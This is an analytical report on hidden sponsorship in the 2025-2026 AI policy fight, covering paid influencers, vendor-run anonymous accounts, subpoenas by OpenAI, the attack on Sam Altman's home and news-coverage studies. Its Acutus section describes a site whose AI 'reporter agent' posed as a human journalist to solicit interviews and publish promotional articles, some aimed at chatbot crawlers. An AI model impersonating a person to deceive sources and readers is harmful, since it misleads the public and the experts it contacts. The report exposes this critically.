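Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, used marketing agencies to recruit online creators. One agency, SM4, tried to recruit Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid political influence on social media, and she described the campaign in WIRED in May 2026. According to passages quoted in Obsolete, agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the aim was to shift public debate subtly.

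The campaign had two phases, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. In the first, creators praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. Some of these posts were labelled as advertising, but viewers could not always tell who had paid for them. In the second, the agencies wanted creators to warn that Chinese AI endangered jobs, private data and national security. They supplied suggested scripts, in which a creator might bring up China while cooking or looking after children. Some creators accepted, but others declined because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China or with mixing politics into posts about home life.

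The agency made one of the offers to the reporter, so the evidence for them is unusually direct. According to Transformer, the agency also told Lorenz that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, which is some evidence of who was in charge. OpenAI told WIRED that it had given neither organisation any funding or other support.

Whether the posts were astroturfing depends on how they were labeled. Viewers of an unlabeled post would take a paid script for a parent's own opinion, which fits the definition. A post marked as an advertisement without the sponsor's name is less deceptive because viewers know that somebody paid for it, but they may assume the sponsor is a software company selling an app rather than a political group trying to influence Congress. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many posts were of each kind.

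Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. According to Obsolete, "John Doomer" answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The post came two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's home, which people associated with the super PAC blamed on this sort of language. "John Doomer" also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog the cooling systems of their data centres.

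In June Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of these accounts. The admission doesn't establish that anyone at Build American AI ordered the posts or had read them. But anyone who quoted "John Doomer" as an example of extremism among supporters of regulation was quoting a contractor for opponents of regulation. This charge leaves less room for doubt than any other in the dispute, because the accused group conceded the main fact. Transformer points out that only days before the admission, OpenAI had published standards under which groups campaigning on AI should "not use tactics like astroturfing".

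### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Chen asked loaded questions, offered only a written interview and included the title of an article that was supposedly not written yet. Calvin could find no trace of the reporter and forwarded the email to Johnston.

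The site opened on 29 December 2025 with no bylines, named editors or stated owner, though its operators promised "independent reporting". Johnston, in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, checked all 94 of its articles with Pangram, a commercial program that detects machine-written text. Pangram classified 69% as fully machine-written, 28% as partly machine-written, and three articles as human-written. Detectors make mistakes, but not enough to explain this result. If people had written all 94 articles and Pangram wrongly flagged one in 20, it would have flagged about five articles rather than 91.

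Johnston found better evidence in the site's code. The page sent to each visitor's browser contained parts of a private editing tool, including a box for "AI Background Context" and a button marked "Generate Story Draft". Other labels referred to an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent", which suggests that Michael Chen was a program. A public data feed also recorded each article's automated review. In a typical case, the user took 44 seconds to deal with all the problems the reviewer had flagged and published the article 10 seconds later. The operators published 42 articles despite an overall verdict of "needs_revision". Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* repeats these findings but relies on Johnston's analysis.

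At least one expert answered such a request believing that it came from people. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Another article attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, for remarks on his podcast about people burning down data centres. It named the clients of his video production firm and reported that Acutus had asked each whether it would keep working with him, which could cost him money even if nobody read the article.

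About 15% of the articles dealt with AI. Many of the others favoured drug companies, the crypto industry, property groups or Republican candidates for the Senate. Johnston thought that this odd mixture resembled a public relations firm's client list, and he traced a connection to Leading the Future in several steps:

1. **Acutus to Novus.** Only four posts on X had linked to the site. Patrick Hynes, the president of a Republican firm called Novus Public Affairs, wrote one of these posts and shared another. Acutus had quoted him as an expert and had promoted causes that matter to his clients. Johnston infers that Novus ran the site.
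2. **Novus to Targeted Victory.** Novus lists Targeted Victory, a Republican consultancy, as a client on its own website.
3. **Targeted Victory to Leading the Future.** Zac Moffatt, the consultancy's chief executive, is one of the two leaders of Leading the Future.
4. **Leading the Future to Acutus.** Nobody has published a payment, contract or instruction that would complete the circle.

The middle two steps are documented, but they don't prove the last one. Novus could have worked for Targeted Victory on something else, or published friendly articles about AI to please a client that never asked for them. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI "circumstantial" and "not a smoking gun". Johnston writes in his headline that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site, but in the article he writes "if I'm right" and "may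 be".

Leading the Future's reply confirmed that one of the network's contractors had used Acutus. In a statement that Obsolete quotes, the group said that it had never heard of the platform before the article appeared, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The statement did not name the vendor or explain what the vendor had used the site for, and the vendor may have used it for another client. The evidence that Leading the Future paid for or directed Acutus remains circumstantial, and the evidence that OpenAI did is weaker still.

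Johnston is not neutral. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter accountability from AI companies and often criticizes OpenAI. He also writes that an anonymous account had been attacking him personally with machine-written posts. A commenter on his article asked his own publication, Model Republic, to state who wrote and paid for it. These are good reasons to be careful with his inferences about Novus and the super PAC, but they matter much less for the code, which a hostile reader could have checked.

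Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that the site had attracted almost no traffic and had published nothing new since the exposure. The site's settings invited the programs that collect text for chatbots, so the operators may have hoped to influence what chatbots told people, but there is no sign that they succeeded.

Acutus was an astroturfing operation regardless of who paid for it, because its operators hid their identities and presented promotional text as independent journalism. The sponsor's identity remains unproven.

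Two other reports offer weaker evidence. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers had written suspiciously similar posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block exports of advanced chips to China. The similarity suggests coordination, but influencers also copy each other, and similarity alone can't identify a sponsor. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes a non-profit that the consultancy Targeted Victory set up and that appears to channel money to the firm. This raises a fair question about Targeted Victory but adds no evidence about Acutus.

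### Humans First

One group that supports strong rules also had a hidden organiser. In 2025 Joe Allen, a former editor on Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, began talking to the leaders of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) about a popular movement against AI companies. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of what followed. In January 2026 Oliver Zhang, the managing director of CAIS, and his colleague Arunim Agarwal incorporated what became Humans First. NBC reported that CAIS had "incubated" the group and given it a start-up loan.

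Humans First launched in March as a non-partisan group. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left half. Its right half had Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. A month later the left half began to split off into its own organisation, and Humans First became a conservative group chaired by Kremer. She said that left and right organise differently and that her supporters would not trust a group with ties to the other side. Allen, who had wanted a non-partisan movement, left the group.

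On 18 May the new group published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his allies, including Bannon. Axios reported that the signatories asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. Their proposal is close to the licensing Altman proposed in 2023 and goes well beyond SB 53. White House officials, even those who supported testing, had backed away from government approval.

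The letter drew more attention to an accusation that was already circulating on the right. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built Humans First to sell their programme to conservatives. The group described itself as a movement that put AI's future "in the hands of everyday people", but Schachtel wrote that its early Instagram account showed hardly anyone but staff of similar organisations. He also wrote that the founders did not mention their jobs at CAIS, which had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.

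Kremer rejected the charge. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that the group had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Coefficient gives away, and that he had not donated to CAIS for several years. She added that CAIS had already spun the group out by the time she joined, and that she was not for sale.

Kremer's answer is incomplete. She later told Transformer that Humans First had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS, and she refused to say how much it owed. Humans First did not respond to a question about other funders. Coefficient had given CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so even if Moskovitz never gave to Humans First directly, some of the money it started with may have come from him. Outsiders can't tell, because they can't see which of CAIS's funds paid for the loan.

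Schachtel offers much less evidence for his larger claim, that the group is a "censorship vehicle". The dangers named in the May letter were biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets, none of which concerns political speech. He concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have come to their views on their own. He is also involved in the debate himself, since Transformer identifies him as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which does not publish its donors either.

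Many people at Humans First's events clearly had their own reasons for coming. The group had announced a national day of protest and invited local groups to sign themselves up. Transformer sent a reporter to one of the events, a protest against a data centre that CoreWeave planned in Kenilworth, New Jersey. More than 30 people, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties, stood in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First except its name. Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in a photograph Humans First had posted were AI-generated.

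Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer discloses in the article. Transformer may therefore have an interest in showing that the protesters are genuine. But it also published the details of the unpaid loan, which embarrass an organisation that Coefficient has supported.

Humans First came close to astroturfing at its launch, because professional staff of a research non-profit had created and financed what they presented as a movement of ordinary people. They did not hide their role thoroughly, since two of them put their names to the incorporation. By the summer, the connection with CAIS was public and conservatives with long careers of their own were running the group, so "fake grassroots" no longer fits well. Humans First still hasn't told its supporters how large the loan was or who else has funded it.

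### Public First Action's donors

Public First Action is open about its goals and its leaders, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, and Anthropic announced both of its donations to the group. But Public First Action does not disclose most of its other donors, whose money its super PACs have used to reach voters.

In April Transformer called this ironic, because Public First Action's website listed "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue in AI policy. The group declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher whose $500,000 donation appeared in public filings because he gave it directly to a super PAC, thought the arrangement was "pretty standard".

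Cohen is right about American politics, and the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Rules for frontier models let outsiders check a technology that might cause a disaster, while donor rules let voters see who is trying to influence them. But Public First Action's accusation that Leading the Future conceals its real aims would be more convincing if Public First Action named its own funders.

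The comparison was also awkward because, when Transformer wrote, no other AI group was moving money from anonymous donors into super PACs. Leading the Future's super PAC named all its contributors, although Build American AI did not. Even those names did not always make the source of the money clear. Perplexity, which may not spend money on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI.

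On the known facts, Public First Action's undisclosed funding is dark money rather than astroturfing, because the group does not pretend to be a spontaneous movement. That doesn't make it less serious. Reporters could find out who was behind the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, but the public may never learn who gave the rest of Public First Action's money. The classification would change if an undisclosed donor turned out to be directing the group's work, which outsiders cannot rule out.

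### Creators paid by supporters of strong rules

Groups that fear an AI catastrophe also extend their reach by paying people with large online audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular programme *SciShow* drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and plans to spend $100,000 a month, enough for 20 videos at the $5,000 that SM4 offered.

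Training programmes pay for content less directly. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required at least 60% of what they posted in that time to be about AI's effects on society. Posts about jobs counted as well as posts about extinction, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI in the workplace.

As with Build American AI, these arrangements involve an advocacy group paying a trusted person to raise its subject. But ControlAI and FLI discussed their spending with a reporter under their own names, and they seem to have left creators more freedom. Hank Green, the host behind *SciShow*, confirmed the paid post and said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. He would be unlikely to say so if he had been reading from a script. Still, requiring fellows to spend 60% of their output on a subject influences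 what they make, and a viewer who comes across a fellow's video may not know that the fellowship exists.

A video sponsored by ControlAI is ordinary sponsorship if its label names the group, but without a label it would be as misleading as an unmarked post about China, even if the creator were sincere. Nobody appears to have checked the labels systematically for either coalition.

### Hidden sponsors and real supporters

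| Case | Who exposed it | What the audience could not see | Evidence | Astroturfing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | San Francisco Standard | That OpenAI founded and funded it | Strong; no published denial found | Yes |
| Build American AI's creators | Lorenz, in WIRED | In some posts, who had paid | Strong for the offers; no count of labels | Yes, where posts had no label |
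| Anonymous accounts on X | Midas Project and Lorenz | That a Build American AI vendor ran them | The group admits it | Yes |
| The Wire by Acutus | Johnston | Who ran it, and that software wrote it | Strong for the software; circumstantial for Leading the Future | Yes, sponsor unproven |
| Humans First | The Dossier and NBC, among others | The role of CAIS at first; still the loan's size and other donors | Documented | Close to it at launch |
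| Public First Action | Transformer | Most donors other than Anthropic | Documented | No; dark money |
| Creators paid by supporters of strong rules | The groups spoke openly | Depends on each video's label | Payments documented | Not shown |

A group with rich funders can still have real supporters. Buses, websites and staff cost money, and a movement whose members have little will often look for a rich donor. Build American AI claims nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, and Johnston objects that it collected them through heavy paid advertising. But a person who sees an advertisement, agrees with it and signs up is a real supporter. Renee Spaziani, who helped to organise the protest in Kenilworth, came to the cause through a Facebook advertisement. A million names show much less commitment than 30 people who turn out in a storm, because signing up takes a few seconds, but weak commitment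 doesn't make the support dishonest.

A better test of concealment is whether people would have taken part if they had known who was behind the campaign. At least two organisations left the coalition when they learned of OpenAI's involvement, so the company had gained endorsements it could not have won openly. On the day of the protest, Spaziani learned about Kremer's part in January 6 but stayed because she cared about the data centre. The comparison is incomplete because nobody seems to have asked the Kenilworth protesters how they felt about the loan from CAIS.

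Contractors make it harder to establish who is responsible. A vendor ran the anonymous accounts, an agency approached the creators, and Leading the Future blamed another vendor for using Acutus. Plagiarism Today argues that sponsors use such layers so they can deny knowledge, but accepts that the denials may be true. A sponsor could support its denials by naming the vendor and publishing the instructions it gave. If it ends the contract without naming the vendor, the public has only the sponsor's word.

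The clearest cases are all on the industry's side, though this may partly reflect who was looking. The Midas Project and Obsolete, both critics of the companies, searched source code and followed anonymous accounts. Investigators on the other side have mostly searched grant databases, which can identify donors but not fake accounts. An equally determined search of the vendors who work for supporters of strong rules might find something similar, though it would not change what Build American AI has already admitted.

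## Subpoenas and charges of extremism against campaigners

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to look for its critics' sponsors. It sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several non-profits that had opposed its plans. Campaigners had to answer questions about a billionaire they said they had never met. Then in April 2026 a man allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and some opponents of strong rules blamed the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Campaigners condemned the violence and said they did not know the man.

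### What OpenAI demanded

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company over its move away from non-profit control. Encode supported some of his arguments in an amicus brief, a filing in which an outsider advises the court. OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of waging a "years-long harassment campaign" against it. On 12 August 2025 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss that claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025). OpenAI therefore had a lawful reason to ask who had been helping Musk.

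That month a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received its own subpoena (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, also received subpoenas, as did the campaign group Eko and the legal non-profit LASST.

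OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later published the nine requests to Encode. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the company who writes as thezvi, reprinted them in full in *OpenAI #15*. Some have much more to do with Musk than others.

| What OpenAI asked Encode for | Connection to the Musk case |
|---|---|
| Any part Musk played in founding or funding Encode | Direct |
| Coordination or messages with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about OpenAI or the case | Direct for Musk; indirect for the others |
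| Any part Musk played in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
| Documents about bids to buy OpenAI | Direct, though Encode had no known role in any bid |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | Only if a funder was acting for Musk |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | Slight; Musk is not mentioned |
| All documents about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | Slight; Musk's involvement is one example of what to include |

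OpenAI had some grounds for naming Meta. Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, and court filings showed that he had approached Zuckerberg about helping to finance a takeover, though Fortune (2026) notes that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed anything. Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015, and FLI later funded Encode, but a decade-old gift is poor evidence that he was behind Encode's brief.

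The request about SB 53 drew the most criticism, because California was still debating the bill when the subpoena arrived. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The bill protected whistleblowers, so those messages might have identified people who had criticised the company in confidence.

### Kwon's reasons and the replies

Kwon wrote that Encode had been quick to side with Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind the group. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents, then negotiate over what the other side will produce. He also said the firm that delivered the papers had phoned Calvin beforehand.

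Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, had earlier accused the groups of evading questions about "who is really funding them". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* describes how little evidence could prompt this suspicion. The chair of CANI, another critical group, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which its elderly owners had named after the street's former name. Six months after O'Leary's remark, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking charities for endorsements without telling them that OpenAI was funding it.

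Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode, had never spoken to it and had nothing to do with SB 53. Encode sent a written objection and handed over nothing. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". He thought the company in effect wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the Midas Project had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

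Kwon's explanation fits Encode better than the other groups. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and had campaigned alongside several of the recipients, noted that LASST, Eko and the Midas Project had filed nothing in Musk's case. All four groups had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon answered that groups such as the Midas Project had backed Musk's position, which raised the same questions about money. But many people in AI safety opposed the restructuring because it would weaken the non-profit's control over the company, and all four groups had publicly criticised Musk, according to Page. Page also noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the case, implying that she had not been subpoenaed.

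Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that speaking up might put his career at risk but that "this doesn't seem great". He believed Musk really was "out to get us" but still thought the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Helen Toner, a former board member, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but objected to "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Days later, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) described the accusation as a cold war breaking into the open.

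Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on it. In one comment, a letter to Governor Newsom's office, the company proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the law's main duties. Kwon's statement is accurate in that OpenAI never asked for a veto, but a bill with that exemption would have required much less of the company.

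### What a subpoena may ask, and what it costs

In a federal civil case, a party's lawyer can subpoena documents from an outsider without first asking a judge. The lawyer must take reasonable steps to spare the recipient undue burden or expense, and the documents must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The judge in a separate suit by Musk's companies considered this test of relevance and proportionality in *Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026).

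A subpoena's recipient can ask the court to cancel it, or can object in writing, usually within 14 days, and then need not produce anything unless a judge orders it. *Benjamin Mann motion to quash deposition subpoena* (2025), from an unrelated case, sets out typical grounds. Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who used to work at OpenAI, argued that he was not a party, that he knew nothing unique, and that the other side had not yet tried to get the information from OpenAI itself. Similarly, OpenAI could have asked Musk about his dealings with Encode, and it already had its own governance records.

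The First Amendment gives political groups further protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let a state obtain the civil rights organisation's membership list, because exposure would frighten people out of joining. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California applied similar reasoning to a campaign's internal messages. Anyone seeking such messages must show that they are highly relevant, that the request is carefully tailored and that the information is unavailable elsewhere. The court limited this rule to private discussions of strategy, so the rule would protect Encode's internal emails about SB 53 better than its letters to legislators. By these standards, OpenAI could probably ask whether Musk had paid Encode, but would struggle to defend a demand for everything about a state bill.

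No court seems to have decided that point. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges and that discovery, the stage at which parties gather evidence, has closed. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that, in a related matter, a federal magistrate judge ruled on 29 August that OpenAI must wait to inquire further into the bid and Meta's part in it. Critics often cite a remark from that month that the court was reconsidering its earlier permission after "having seen the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting. The remark concerned the inquiry into the bid, so it is not a ruling on the non-profits' subpoenas.

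OpenAI later defeated Musk at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). The verdict did not settle who paid for the non-profits' campaigns. OpenAI still accuses Musk on its website of running a smear campaign through intermediaries, but it does not appear to have published evidence that he funded any of these groups.

Even a valid subpoena can be expensive. Suppose a small group has 10,000 emails that might match the request. A lawyer who reads 50 an hour needs 200 hours, which at $500 an hour comes to $100,000. A written objection costs far less, but the group can't know in advance whether the other side will then drop the request. People who write to the group also learn that the company they are discussing may obtain their messages. Page called the result "an effective tax on criticism".

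Johnston avoided producing most of what OpenAI wanted, but when he tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The subpoenas also unsettled groups that never received one. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons charity leaders are uneasy about the company.

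The claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone is an inference, and Kwon denies it. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Johnston found the timing suspicious because the attorneys general of California and Delaware were about to decide on the restructuring. But discovery was also about to close, and lawyers commonly send their demands before such a deadline. The technology journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests as routine rather than offering that explanation.

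### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and escaped on foot. Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports that about an hour later police detained a 20-year-old after a call about a man threatening to burn down another building. That building was OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors charged the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder.

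Much of the evidence about his motive comes from his own writing. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes his Substack posts about death, destiny and existential risk, and says officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on the chat platform Discord, after a war against machines in the *Dune* novels. If the reports are accurate, fear of extinction was probably a large part of his motive.

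His connection with organised campaigning looks slight. PauseAI said he had no role in the group, had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and had posted about 34 messages there. According to the group's statement in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), none explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder reported that he told the server in early December that "it's time to actually act", and that a moderator replied that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI removed him only after the attack.

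Other incidents that spring had different or unknown causes. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people over shots fired at Altman's house and released them pending investigation, with no reported link to Moreno-Gama. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of a councillor who had voted for a data centre, leaving a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*. A person could be angry about a local data centre without holding any belief about superintelligence.

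### The dispute over blame

Transformer reported that people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many people outside the industry joked about it or seemed pleased. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, a term opponents of strong regulation apply to everyone from MIRI's researchers to supporters of disclosure laws. People associated with Leading the Future blamed campaigners' rhetoric, and Acutus, the machine-written news site, tied PauseAI to "anti-technology extremism". According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Acutus had asked the group about "escalating anti-AI radicalism" in February, two months before the attack.

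Others blamed the industry for the attack. Freethought Blogs' *It’s going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) quotes an argument that executives have said AI could end humanity, so anyone who believed them might consider force "a rational action". The argument holds Altman and his colleagues responsible, rather than Eliezer Yudkowsky and the activists.

Both accusations assume that believing AI threatens human extinction leads naturally to violence. It does so only if the believer also thinks an attack would reduce the danger, and burning Altman's house would not have stopped OpenAI or its rivals. An attack would also probably turn the public against supporters of regulation. But a desperate person may decide that his own attack will be the exception to these practical objections. Campaigners leave him less room to argue if they also say that killing people is wrong, whatever it might achieve.

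The publicity brought questions for two protest groups in particular, PauseAI and Stop AI, which *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) profiled that week. PauseAI holds legal demonstrations, while Stop AI practises civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. Stop AI's commitment to non-violence had already been seriously tested in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a reported threat from a former member of the group. Stop AI disowned him and said it had warned the police.

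Some campaigners have made statements that their critics can use against them. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, and he has since said that he opposes violence by individuals, but the sentence still lets opponents associate the cause with bombing. The broadcaster John Sherman drew similar criticism for a podcast remark about burning data centres. Landymore gives only the subject of the remark. Its wording matters because predicting that frightened people will burn buildings is very different from approving of it or urging them to do it.

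### When a warning makes the speaker responsible

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the American government may punish a speaker for advocating violence only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protected a speech by Charles Evers, a civil rights leader in Mississippi, who had told a crowd that people who broke a boycott of white-owned shops would have their necks broken. The Court ruled this way partly because no violence followed soon afterwards. It added that nobody is liable for a group's violence merely for belonging to the group. A general warning that AI may kill everyone is much further from incitement than what Evers said.

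People can be morally responsible for violence without being legally liable for it, but warning of a danger is not enough to make them responsible. If it were, Altman would share the blame for the attack on his own home, since he signed the extinction statement in 2023. Marc Andreessen, who calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", would share the blame for any attack on a regulator. A society that assigned blame this way could not discuss pandemics or nuclear war either.

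Speakers are more responsible for a listener's violence if they publish an executive's home address, praise an attack, tell followers that peaceful methods have failed, or ignore someone who seems to be planning violence. PauseAI's moderator did not ignore the message in December. The group might have removed the sender sooner, but people also write "it's time to actually act" before a demonstration, and moderators could hardly ban everyone who used the phrase.

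People who accuse campaigners of inciting violence should be able to cite the words that incited it. Those who blamed PauseAI have not cited any from its leaders. Some of the most violent language in circulation came from "John Doomer", an account run by a vendor for Build American AI. Sherman's remark is a fairer target for criticism because he made it himself. But Acutus went beyond criticism when it contacted his firm's clients without having shown that anyone had acted on what he said.

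## How news coverage and public opinion respond

Opponents of strong rules accuse journalists of spreading panic about AI, while critics focused on its present harms accuse them of repeating the industry's hype. The largest counts of what news sites publish about AI stop in October 2024, so they miss the data-centre protests and hacking incidents of 2026, but they cover the period when most people first heard of the subject.

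### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage from the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with coverage from the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They excluded paywalled papers, such as the *New York Times*, on which many earlier studies had relied.

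The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but its monthly averages rose a little over sixfold, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after. Even that increase may be slightly overstated, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages.

They then used a program to label the situations described in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, such as somebody warning somebody else. Linguists call these situations "semantic frames", and they are much narrower than frames in Entman's sense. Warnings tripled as a share of all labels after the launch. Together, the labels connected with danger rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19% of the total. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, partly because articles also mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average instead of 8.8.

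Two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and found a bigger change. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the launch and about two-thirds of those from after it. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger or there was no clear risk. Much of the increase came from practical problems such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of sentences with a vague threat roughly doubled, to about 30%.

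ChatGPT may not have caused all of this. The second period includes the pause letter and ends the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the campaigners.

News coverage gives mixed support to DAIR's objection to describing machines as minds. The share of sentences describing AI as thinking, knowing or speaking fell from 3.2% to 2.3%, probably because journalists had begun to mention AI in ordinary stories about business and politics. But readers saw about five times as many of these sentences because there were so many more articles.

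### Which harms get covered

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos carried out two larger counts. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, they collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the harms in each article and sorted them by type, finding at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

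| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human contact | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

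An article can count in several rows. Existential risk ranks fifth of six, but the researchers began with twelve types of harm and dropped the six that GPT-4o was bad at recognising. Even with the remaining six, it put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. Opposition to data centres became a national story only after the period studied, which may partly explain the low figure for the environment.

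How often news outlets mention existential risks varies with their political bias and region. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned these risks in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for those with a left-wing bias. European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned them most often, and African outlets least often.

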